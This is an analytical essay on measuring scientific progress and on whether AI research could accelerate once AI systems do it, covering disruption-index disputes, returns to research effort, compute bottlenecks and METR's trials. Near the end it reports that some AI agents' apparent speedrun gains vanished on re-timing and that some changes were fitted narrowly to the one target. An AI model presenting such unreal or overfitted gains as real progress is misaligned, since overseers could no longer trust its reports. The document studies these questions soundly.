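Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, looked for a measure of knowledge that does not depend on the number of papers. She split the titles of 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine into phrases such as "scanning tunneling microscopy" and counted the distinct ones in batches of 10,000 phrases, each taken from roughly 3,000 articles. The yearly number of papers rose a hundredfold or more, but the number of distinct phrases per batch rose roughly linearly and only by a factor of a few. When physicists published only a fifth as many papers during the Second World War, the variety of their phrases did not fall. *Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) reports a similar pattern in computational linguistics.

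The result shows that papers are a poor measure of knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that knowledge grows linearly. A batch of 10,000 phrases can't contain more than 10,000 different ones. If a field began with 3,000 and the number doubled every 16 years, as the number of physics papers did, it would reach the maximum in 28 years. The count therefore couldn't have grown at that pace over the century that Milojević studied. It could have grown exponentially at a slower pace, but this is hard to distinguish from linear growth, since growth of just under 1 per cent a year also produces a threefold rise over 117 years. A larger literature may also contain many rare concepts that a batch of fixed size misses.

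For their 2018 article *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare the importance of pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field, such as the neutron and the cosmic microwave background. Each decade's score was the chance that a discovery from that decade was judged more important than one from another decade. In the 93 physicists' comparisons, the 1910s, 1920s and 1930s scored highest, and later decades scored lower, with a partial recovery in the 1960s. Chemists and medical researchers rated discoveries from the second half of the century slightly above those from the first.

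Because the number of prizes per year is fixed, equal scores in every decade would mean that the total importance of prizewinning work grows linearly. In the AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet describes the graph as flat in all disciplines, although the physics scores fell. The fixed number of prizes also excludes some discoveries of equal merit. But a committee choosing from a larger pool should find better winners, so flat scores still suggest that the average discovery has become less important. However, the scientists' judgments may be biased toward older discoveries, which have had more time to enter textbooks and lead to later work.

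Samuel Arbesman's *Quantifying the ease of scientific discovery* (2011) uses size to measure how easy things are to find. Naturalists tended to find large mammals before small ones, and astronomers found large asteroids first. The heaviest chemical elements are rare or unstable, so Arbesman counted heavier elements as harder to find. In all three cases, the ease of discovery fell roughly exponentially. If effort grows as fast as ease declines, discoveries arrive at a steady rate, which is again linear progress.

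The number of discoveries also depends on tools and on how much is left to find. Astronomers knew of fewer than 500 asteroids in 1900 and know of more than a million today, because automated telescopes can record thousands in a night and small asteroids are far more common than large ones. Chemists have found only 118 elements, including all the stable ones. We therefore can't tell from a steady decline in size how much work the next discovery takes.

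In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner took about 7,200 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate peaked in 1873 and then fell to about seven innovations per billion people per year, the same as in 1600. Huebner expected it to fall to the level of the Dark Ages by 2024.

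Dividing by a growing population makes linear progress look like decline, because a constant number of innovations a year means fewer per person. At seven innovations a year per billion people, about half a billion people produced roughly 4 in 1600 and 6.5 billion produced about 45 in 2005, so the yearly total rose more than tenfold. Kurzweil objected that the list was arbitrary, and the futurist John Smart argued that much recent innovation happens inside machines, where users don't notice it. A history book also has limited space, and its editors can't yet know which recent inventions will matter. Huebner's count shows at most that innovation as historians record it grew more slowly than population after 1873.

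### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones proposed a reason why researchers might each achieve less than their predecessors. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) starts from the fact that knowledge accumulates but every child is born without it. As knowledge grows, people must learn more before they can add to it. They can study longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or master a narrower part of their field. Narrow specialists then need colleagues who know the other parts, so teams grow.

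He found all three trends among American inventors in the last quarter of the twentieth century. The age at which inventors got their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. The chance that an inventor switched fields between patents fell by about 6 per cent per decade. The average number of inventors per patent rose by about 17 per cent per decade.

Benjamin Jones found that teams were larger and inventors more specialised in fields with a deeper stock of knowledge. Cheaper travel and communication could also have made teams grow, but cheaper communication alone would not explain these differences between fields. The age at first invention hardly differed between fields. Jones's explanation is that few young people would choose a field that required extra years of study for the same reward, so people in deeper fields learn a narrower part instead.

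The later start has a small effect by itself. After seventy years, a delay growing by 0.6 years per decade would shorten a 35-year career by 12 per cent. Growth in team size matters more, since 17 per cent per decade compounds to a threefold increase over the same period. If a patent represents the same amount of progress throughout, the two trends together leave one career's work producing about 30 per cent as many patents as before. This is a substantial decline, but much smaller than the 23-fold rise in American research effort that failed to raise growth.

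Milojević's data fit the idea that large teams consist of specialists who work on a narrow range of problems. In physics and astronomy, papers with ten authors contained 85 per cent as many distinct phrases as the same quantity of papers by single authors or small teams. Physics papers with more than a hundred authors contained only 35 per cent as many. When she mixed papers from large teams into a batch by single authors, the variety of phrases fell immediately, so the large teams were not covering topics that the single authors had missed.

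### The disruption index

A much-discussed measure of scientific progress uses citations to ask whether new work replaces old work. Suppose that paper B cites an older paper, A, and that a third paper, C, appears later. If C cites B but not A, B seems to have made A unnecessary and scores 1. If C cites both, B has built on A without replacing it and scores −1. If C cites only A, B scores 0. With many later papers, the index is the average of these scores:

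CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, B the number that cite both it and its references, and R the number that cite only its references. For example, if five later papers cite only the new one, two cite both and three cite only its references, the index is 0.3.

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Park, Leahey and Funk calculated the index for 25 million papers and 3.9 million patents, counting citations from the first five years. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Kohn and Sham's paper on calculating the behaviour of electrons, work that also won a Nobel Prize, scores −0.22 because it extended an existing theorem. Between 1945 and 2010, the average for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. The average for drug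 and medical patents fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010.

The number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed nearly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously. Kortum's random search model similarly predicts a nearly constant flow of record-breaking ideas when the number of draws grows exponentially. If the flow of highly disruptive papers is constant, their cumulative number grows linearly, but knowledge doesn't necessarily do so, since less disruptive work like Kohn and Sham's also adds to it.

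Park and colleagues offered changes in language as separate evidence. They found that the ratio of different words to total words in paper titles fell by 76 to 88 per cent, whereas Milojević found that titles had become more varied. The results probably differ mainly because she compared equal amounts of text. Longer texts repeat more words, so the ratio falls as the literature grows. If the number of different words rises with the square root of the total, fifty times as many titles would cut the ratio by 86 per cent without any change in how scientists write.

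### Papers with no recorded references

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) raised a more serious objection to the decline in the index itself in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*. A paper that lists no references can't share citations with them, so it scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. The critics found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1. A software bug had dropped them from the original study's graphs of the distribution, but they remained in the averages. Most of those patents had no recorded references. The same was true of nearly all the papers that scored 1 in SciSciNet, a freely available database that the critics used as a substitute for the original one. In random samples of 100, they found that 93 per cent of the papers and 98 per cent of the patents did have references, which the databases had missed.

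Suppose, for example, that papers with references always average 0.02, while records without references score 1. If 30 per cent of records lack references in an early year, the overall average is 0.31. If only 2 per cent lack them in a later year, it is 0.04. The average has fallen by 87 per cent, although properly recorded papers are no less disruptive on average. When Holst and colleagues removed the papers that scored 1, almost all of the decline for papers disappeared, and the decline for patents shrank.

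*Nature* published the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026. In an earlier version of the reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) accuse the critics of using poor data. They estimate that a fifth of the critics' matched sample consisted of editorials, obituaries, book reviews and even children's books, which are not research and have no references to record. Of 48 papers from the critics' sample that also appear in the original database, 45 had their references properly recorded there.

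Park and colleagues also applied the critics' own statistical adjustment to their original data. The index for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly as much as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. This decline is statistically significant, but with more than 22 million papers even a small change would be. It is only about a sixth to a quarter of the original falls of 0.48 in the social sciences and 0.36 in the physical sciences, though the comparison is rough because the adjustment also allows for other changes in citation. Both sides can still be right, because missing references may account for most of the original decline but not all of it.

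The critics now make a more cautious claim. In the title of their *Nature* article, they say only that such errors "can partially drive" the decline, and Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where most of them work, adds in a statement that the correction doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking. Outsiders can't easily settle the rest of the dispute because, as Curry and Waltman (2026) point out in *Disruption eruption*, the original study used a commercial database that its authors were not allowed to share.

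Reference lists have also become longer, which would be a problem even with complete records. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, show that this pushes the index towards zero. Suppose that 30 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both the new paper and its references, and 10 cite only its references, for an index of 0.4. If longer lists lead another 50 papers to cite only its references, the index falls to 0.2, although citations to the new paper have not changed. After adjusting for this, Petersen and colleagues found a very slight rise in disruption between 2005 and 2015. Their data begin in 1995, however, after the steepest part of the original decline.

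*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the question, most of which report a decline. Some compare the wording of patents, the features of cars or the sales of competing firms instead of using citations. But the studies are not 105 independent tests, because many apply similar indices to overlapping databases. The original authors also helped compile the list. The exceptions include one study reporting that AI research became more disruptive after 2014. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) reports that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially in information technology.

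### Crowded fields and ageing scientists

If disruption has declined, the cause may be how scientists work rather than harder problems. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that when a field publishes more papers in a year, a larger share of its citations goes to papers that are already highly cited. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received about 9 per cent of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and about 17 per cent when it published 100,000. New papers in large fields were less likely to become highly cited or to displace earlier work.

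Chu and Evans suggest that readers who face too many papers fall back on well-known ones, which makes it hard for good new ideas to get attention. In Jones's equation, this would be a stepping-on-toes effect rather than a fishing-out effect, and better ways of sorting papers could recover some of the loss. However, large fields also tend to be older and may have fewer easy discoveries left, and comparing fields by size can't fully rule out this explanation.

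Researchers' age may also matter. Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin and their co-authors followed the careers of 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative* summarises their finding that scientists become less likely to produce disruptive work as they get older, and more attached to the papers they read when young. In 1994, American universities stopped forcing professors to retire at 70. American scientists then began citing older work than their British colleagues, who still had to retire at 65.

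Slower growth in the number of scientists makes the profession older. If careers last 45 years, 57 per cent of scientists have less than 15 years' experience when their number doubles every 15 years, but a third do when it is constant. Slower recruitment could therefore explain part of any decline in disruption. Cui and Lin's study also measures disruption through citations, so some of the doubts about the index apply to it too.

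### AI tools and the burden of knowledge

AI tools could lighten the burden of knowledge by finding and explaining what specialists in other fields know. We would then expect researchers to start earlier, move between fields more often and work in smaller teams. So far, the clearest effect is on the number of papers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of 2.1 million preprints by Kusumegi and colleagues (2025). In that study, researchers who adopted language models produced 24 to 89 per cent more papers, depending on their field and background. The gains were especially large for non-native English speakers, which suggests that much of the help was with writing.

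Hao and colleagues (2026) studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. They also became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. Benjamin Jones found a smaller change than this in the age at first patent over two decades, although leading a project is not the same as getting a first patent. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because ambitious and well-funded scientists are probably quicker to adopt new tools.

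For science as a whole, the same study found that AI use was associated with a 4.6 per cent narrower range of topics and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists, as researchers moved towards areas with plenty of data. If AI were helping people move into unfamiliar fields, we would expect the opposite. A narrower range need not be harmful if the chosen problems are more fruitful, but Castellacci and colleagues find no gains in novelty or disruption to match the rise in papers.

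Whether AI makes learning easier seems to depend on how people use it. In two experiments by Lehmann and colleagues (2025), which the same review describes, students learned to program with or without a language model. On average, students learned as much with the model as without it. Students who asked it for solutions covered more material but understood less, while those who asked for explanations understood more.

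More papers also mean more work for readers and reviewers. An audit of 2.5 million medical papers found one invented reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, up from one for every 2,828 in 2023. In July 2026 Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, argued that AI had made scientific publishing slower, worse and more expensive. Zhao Bin of Fudan University replied in Huxiu's *AI在科学出版中并非更慢更差更贵* (2026) that these are early problems, that AI can also help detect misconduct, and that the real cause is a system that rewards scientists for publishing. Chu and Evans's results suggest that extra papers could make it harder for new ideas to get attention even if every paper were sound.

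These studies mostly concern AI as an assistant to human scientists. If AI systems did the research themselves, the burden of knowledge would matter much less because, as Yudkowsky argued, copying a program also copies what it has learned.

### What a flat line can mean

The measures of output in this section are poorly suited to detecting exponential growth. The number of distinct phrases in a batch can't exceed the total number of phrases in it, the Nobel committees award a fixed number of prizes, and the disruption index can't exceed 1 and drifts towards zero as reference lists grow.

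Several of the measures also compare new work with earlier work. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) argue in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* that the index captures how far a paper displaces its most-cited reference, much as light bulbs replaced candles. A paper can get the same score whether its method is twice as good as the old one or a hundred times as good. If each generation of methods were twice as good as the last and displaced it to the same degree, the index would stay flat while the quality of the methods grew exponentially. The physicists in Collison and Nielsen's survey may have judged discoveries similarly, by how much each one changed the physics of its time.

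Inventors' ages and team sizes have no such ceiling, and both have risen. The evidence they provide that research now takes more human time is better than the evidence from the other measures that knowledge grows linearly.

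## Returns to research effort in AI, estimated from its history

Researchers can measure progress in AI software by how fast the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. This is a better measure of research output than papers or citations. AI software is also an unusually informative case because AI systems may come to do the research that improves it. If they do all of it on a fixed stock of hardware, progress speeds up when the return to research, r, is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. Researchers can estimate r before that happens, using the years in which people did the work.

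### Why test scores mislead

A more obvious measure of progress is how well AI systems do on exams. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) compared spending on AI research with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Yearly spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, but the yearly gain in the score fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025. El Louadi reads this as diminishing returns and as evidence against self-improving AI.

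Gains on MMLU must shrink as scores approach 100 per cent, whether or not research has become less productive, so we can't tell from the scores whether it has. If a model's score rises from 60 to 80, then to 90, then to 95, the gains shrink from 20 points to 10 to 5, although the number of errors halves each time. Even if each doubling requires more work than the last, progress could still accelerate, as long as the research workforce grows faster than the work required.

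Measuring efficiency avoids the ceiling on scores by fixing the score and tracking how much computing power it takes to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

When growth is steady, Jones's equation implies that

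r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues applied this to the leading AI companies. They assumed that efficiency and research effort both triple every year. Both continuous growth rates are then ln 3, or about 1.10, so r is 1, which is on the dividing line. If effort doubled each year instead, r would be about 1.6, and if it quadrupled, r would be about 0.8.

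Their measure of effort combines researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI assistants, and weights each input's growth rate by its share of spending. These weights are right if companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, because an extra dollar then adds the same amount of research whichever input it buys. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Suppose that a third of the money goes to staff and the rest to computing power that grows as fast as the stock of chips. Then r is 1.07 if staff numbers double each year and 0.95 if they triple, so uncertainty about hiring alone can move the estimate from above 1 to below 1.

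The formula can also be badly wrong when growth isn't steady. A team of constant size has zero growth in effort, so any progress would give an infinite r, even if that progress slowed every year. The value of r depends on how fast cumulative effort grows, which in a young project is much faster than the team grows. If a new team grows by 20 per cent in its second year, its cumulative effort more than doubles.

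### Chess programs, computer vision and other software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r for five kinds of software. It fits versions of Jones's equation that allow for random fluctuations, instead of relying on the simple ratio.

Their best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program. They counted a gain of about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency, and measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on the project's shared testing platform. Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, so the simple ratio gives r = 2.4. The full method gives 0.83, which implies that 23 per cent annual growth in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent. Stockfish improved faster than that because it had not yet settled into steady growth, so the simple ratio overstated the return.

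The table gives all five results. The range for chess assumes that errors follow a normal distribution.

| Software | Period | Simple ratio | Estimate of r | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–24 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Computer vision | 2012–22 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 2015–19 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 1997–2018 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
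| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. All five estimates are well above the figure of about 0.3 for the American economy and below the figure of about 5 for computer chips.

Each estimate except the one for chess depends on a single observation, the average growth of efficiency over the whole period. One observation can't determine λ, β and the overall productivity of research, so Erdil and colleagues started with a wide range of possible values, from about 0.03 to 37 for r, and used the observation to narrow it. They warn that with so little data nobody can check whether the equation fits, and that the results depend on the starting assumptions. The observation for SAT solvers is especially rough, because it is based on a study's conclusion that better algorithms had contributed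 at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues therefore assumed that the algorithms' efficiency doubled every two years, as in Moore's law.

Erdil and colleagues measured research effort in these four fields by counting the authors who published on each subject. In computer vision, that number must have grown by nearly 90 per cent a year to produce the ratio in the table. They counted only authors who worked on deep learning, the method based on large neural networks, and there were few of them in 2012. A count of everyone in computer vision would probably have grown more slowly, which would give a higher r.

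Longer records don't necessarily help. Erdil and colleagues also re-examined the data that Bloom and colleagues used for the American economy, which had 67 yearly figures. They got a similar value of r, about 0.25, but research effort and productivity had risen so closely together that the figures were only about as useful as three for telling λ and β apart. They couldn't rule out that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. The whole method has this problem, because the steady growth that makes the simple ratio valid also makes it hard to show that the effort caused the progress. In chess, effort and efficiency moved more independently, and the data show a link, although people may also run more tests when they expect to find improvements.

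### From past software to automated research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses these results to try to estimate what r would be if AI systems did all AI research. Eth and Davidson give most weight to computer vision, where the estimate is 1.4, and mention unpublished work suggesting that r is at least as high for language models. As a rough check, they also estimate r for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems became 28 per cent more efficient a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, which gives r = 4.

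They then adjust r upward twice. The first adjustment is for improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as tools and instructions that help a finished model do more. The second is for new abilities, which measures of efficiency mostly miss. ChatGPT, for instance, was far more useful than its underlying model, but it did not make that model cheaper to train. Each adjustment could raise r by up to a factor of two, and their best guess after both is 1 to 4.

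Finally, they reduce this to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly. Some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from running more and larger experiments, an increase that would not continue if the hardware were fixed.

The remaining range includes both slowing and accelerating progress. If efficiency first doubles in a month and crowding causes no losses, then at r = 0.5 the next three doublings take two, four and eight months. At r = 2, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take about three and a half months in total. The adjustments are judgments rather than measurements, and they are as large as the differences they are meant to settle. Forethought acknowledges the uncertainty but still thinks an acceleration is at least decently likely.

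Another problem is that the computer-vision figures concern the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI systems a company can use as researchers depends on the computing power needed to run them. For language models of a given quality, Forethought reports that the computing power needed for training halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, and that the price of running them halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021. Cheaper hardware and smaller profit margins explain part of the fall in price, so Forethought assumes that training and running efficiency each double every six months.

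### What has changed since 2024

Almost all these data come from a time when people did the research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation dates from September 2026, but it combines an efficiency estimate from 2024 with effort figures that leave out this increase. Their result of r = 1 is therefore not a new measurement of research in which AI does much of the work.

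If efficiency still tripled every year while total effort grew tenfold, the ratio would fall to about 0.5. But the ratio would be a poor estimate of the true return, because effort that jumps within a few months is far from growing steadily. The growth of efficiency is also hard to measure, because companies release little information about the computing power used for their recent models.

Prices are easier to observe. Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which the price of reaching a fixed score on various tests has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year since 2023. As with the earlier prices, competition and better hardware account for part of the fall. For models that anyone can download and run, they estimate that software alone gives about a threefold gain a year, which is no faster than the gain older studies estimated for training.

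### Three times a year or ten

Because nobody observes algorithmic progress directly, researchers usually infer it the way economists infer total factor productivity. They take the total improvement and subtract what extra computing power would have achieved with unchanged algorithms.

Using this approach, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and their co-authors found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that efficiency rose about threefold a year in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Their 95 per cent range for the doubling time was 5 to 14 months, or growth of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

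Other estimates cover all the software that goes into a model, including the later stages of training. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker (2025) put the yearly gain at 3.5-fold, while Ho put it at tenfold in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026). Genewein and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and others that combined many tests and found a gain of about sixfold. The table shows what each rate would mean for r.

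| Efficiency gain per year | r if effort triples yearly | r if effort doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Ho and Besiroglu) | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3.5-fold (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker) | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 6-fold (Ho and Denain) | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 10-fold (Ho) | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The estimates range from threefold to tenfold partly because the lowest one covers only pretraining. But the 3.5-fold and tenfold estimates both cover the software as a whole, and they imply very different futures.

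The broader estimates also depend on what counts as research. In a 2025 essay that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, through better filtering of text and heavy spending on material for the later stages of training. If he is right, some of the measured gain came from buying data, so the growth of research effort should include that spending. Including it would lower r if spending on data has grown faster than the rest of the effort.

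### Gains that depend on scale

Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, question whether algorithmic progress has a single rate. Earlier work had implied that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested small models and reviewed published results, but could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The advantage of transformers grows with the size of the training run. The researchers estimate that progress in pretraining was about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If research effort tripled every year, r would be about 0.4 for small models and 0.8 for the largest.

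Growth in computing power can be mistaken for a steady flow of new ideas. Suppose a new algorithm's advantage over the old one doubles whenever the training run becomes ten times larger. The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, so the measured advantage would rise by about 50 per cent a year even if nobody invented anything after the first year.

This could matter a great deal if AI systems took over research while the hardware stayed fixed. Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple formulas for AI capability, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. In the usual one, capability is A × T. In an extreme version of scale dependence, it is

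min(A, T) × T,

so better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computing power to use them. If A and T both rise from 10 to 100, capability rises from 100 to 10,000 under either formula, so a history in which the two grew together can't distinguish between them. If A then rises to 10,000 while T stays at 100, capability rises another hundredfold under the usual formula and not at all under the extreme one.

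Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason why history may exaggerate the problem. Companies expected to have more computing power every year, so they looked for algorithms that would work well at larger scales. Researchers who knew their hardware would never grow would look for different ones. Progress on one small model gives this idea some support. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700. That is about 2.5-fold a year, well above the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for small models, although one much-studied model may not be typical.

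On the other hand, Forethought warns that r could fall below its historical value on fixed hardware. Each increase in computing power may have given researchers easy improvements that nobody had tried at that scale, and without further increases these would run out.

### Researchers and experiments

AI companies use most of their research computing power for experiments. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the final training of OpenAI's models took only about 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024. If AI systems greatly increased the number of researchers but not the number of chips, the effect on AI progress would depend on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments.

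Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs. Suppose the number of researchers rises a thousandfold while computing power stays the same, and the two inputs have equal weight at the start. With an elasticity of 2, research effort rises about 270-fold. With an elasticity of 1, it rises 32-fold. With an elasticity of ½, it only doubles, and adding more researchers has almost no effect.

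The elasticity also changes the condition for acceleration. If it is above 1, researchers matter more as they become plentiful, so r > 1 is eventually enough. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments eventually limits progress, and no value of r can sustain an acceleration. If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by the researchers' share of spending must be above 1. With a share of one-third, for example, r must be above 3.

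Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company that can easily replace researchers with computing power should buy much more of it per researcher. In their first version, which counts all research computing power equally, they estimate an elasticity above 1, which makes the two inputs substitutes. In their second, which measures computing power by how many experiments it allows at close to the size of the largest models, they estimate an elasticity below 1, which makes the inputs complements.

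The same records can produce both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to a researcher's salary, and a company responds by using 100 times as much per researcher. A tenfold fall in price has led to a hundredfold rise in use, so the elasticity is 2. Now suppose the largest models have grown a thousandfold over the same period, and only experiments about as large as those models are useful. Each experiment now costs 100 times as much relative to a salary, and the company can run only a tenth as many per researcher. A hundredfold rise in price has led to a tenfold fall in use, so the elasticity is ½.

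Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which is fair, because four companies' purchases can't show how large an experiment must be to teach researchers something. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. This is good evidence that small experiments can forecast the performance of a known design. It is weaker evidence that they can identify the best new design, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important new design had a much smaller advantage in small models. Researchers could still find some of these designs without a full-scale test by training a series of small models and measuring how a design's advantage grows with size.

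More efficient software could ease the shortage too. If a better algorithm matches GPT-3's performance with a tenth of the computing power, a laboratory can run ten times as many experiments at that level. The number of these experiments grows in proportion to efficiency, so if they are enough for research to progress, r > 1 is again sufficient for acceleration. But if researchers must test each idea in the largest training run their hardware allows, better software makes the model from each run more capable without increasing the number of runs.

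## Tests of whether AI now speeds up AI research

Most estimates of the return to research come from years when people did nearly all the work. An ideal test of whether AI systems now speed up AI research would let some researchers use them, bar others from using them, and compare the results. Only a few experiments come close to this, and most other figures come from the companies that build the systems.

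### Trials with programmers

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran the best-designed experiment, although it concerns programming and not AI research as a whole. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 programmers who completed 246 tasks in software projects they had known for five years on average. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used a code editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet models.

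Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time per task by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119, and the programmer thought it had taken 80, so they overestimated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

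METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and newly recruited programmers took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by late 2025, because the trial had lost some of the people and tasks that would have shown a speedup. Programmers held back tasks they expected AI to help with, since random assignment might have forced them to do those tasks without it.

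Another difficulty, mentioned in METR's *February 2026 progress report*, is that many programmers now run several AI agents at once. Suppose a programmer without AI needs 90 minutes for each of three tasks, or four and a half hours in total. With three agents working in parallel, each task takes two hours, but all three are done at the end of that time. Measured per task, the work takes a third longer with AI, although the programmer finishes in less than half the time.

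Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's own estimates. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates of their gain from AI ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. If they overrated AI as much as the programmers did in 2025, the true figure would be between 0.9 and 1.3 times. The error may well have changed since then, but we can't tell from the survey whether it has.

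### Agents on a well-optimised program

Faster programming matters for the growth models only if it makes AI improve faster. METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) tests this more directly, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

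METR first estimated how much human work these gains had taken. It used a language model to estimate the hours spent on each record from the code, and asked two leading contestants how long six of their own records had taken. The contestants' total for those six was 58 per cent higher than the model's, so METR raised all the model's estimates by that much. The adjusted total was about 1,650 hours, or $250,000 at $150 an hour. Since the start of 2025, each 1 per cent improvement had taken about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500.

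That cost hardly changed while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's equation, this means a β of about zero, so proportional gains remained about as hard as before. The two contestants felt that improvements in their tools and intuition had roughly offset the growing scarcity of remaining ideas.

METR doubts that the cost would stay constant over a wider range. Before 2025, a 1 per cent gain cost only about $200, because contestants mostly imported techniques that other people had already developed. The language model's estimates of human effort are also crude. It estimated seven hours for a record on which one contestant reported working 40.

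METR then had AI agents try to beat the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR timed the programs again. GPT-5.5 achieved a real improvement of about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth 50 to 60 per cent of those gains. Some of the other changes worked only because the agent had fitted them closely to this one target.

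The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR puts the horizon at $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people could achieve a 1 per cent gain for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400. Even the highest figure is small compared with the $250,000 of human work behind the records, and METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on progress in the contest.

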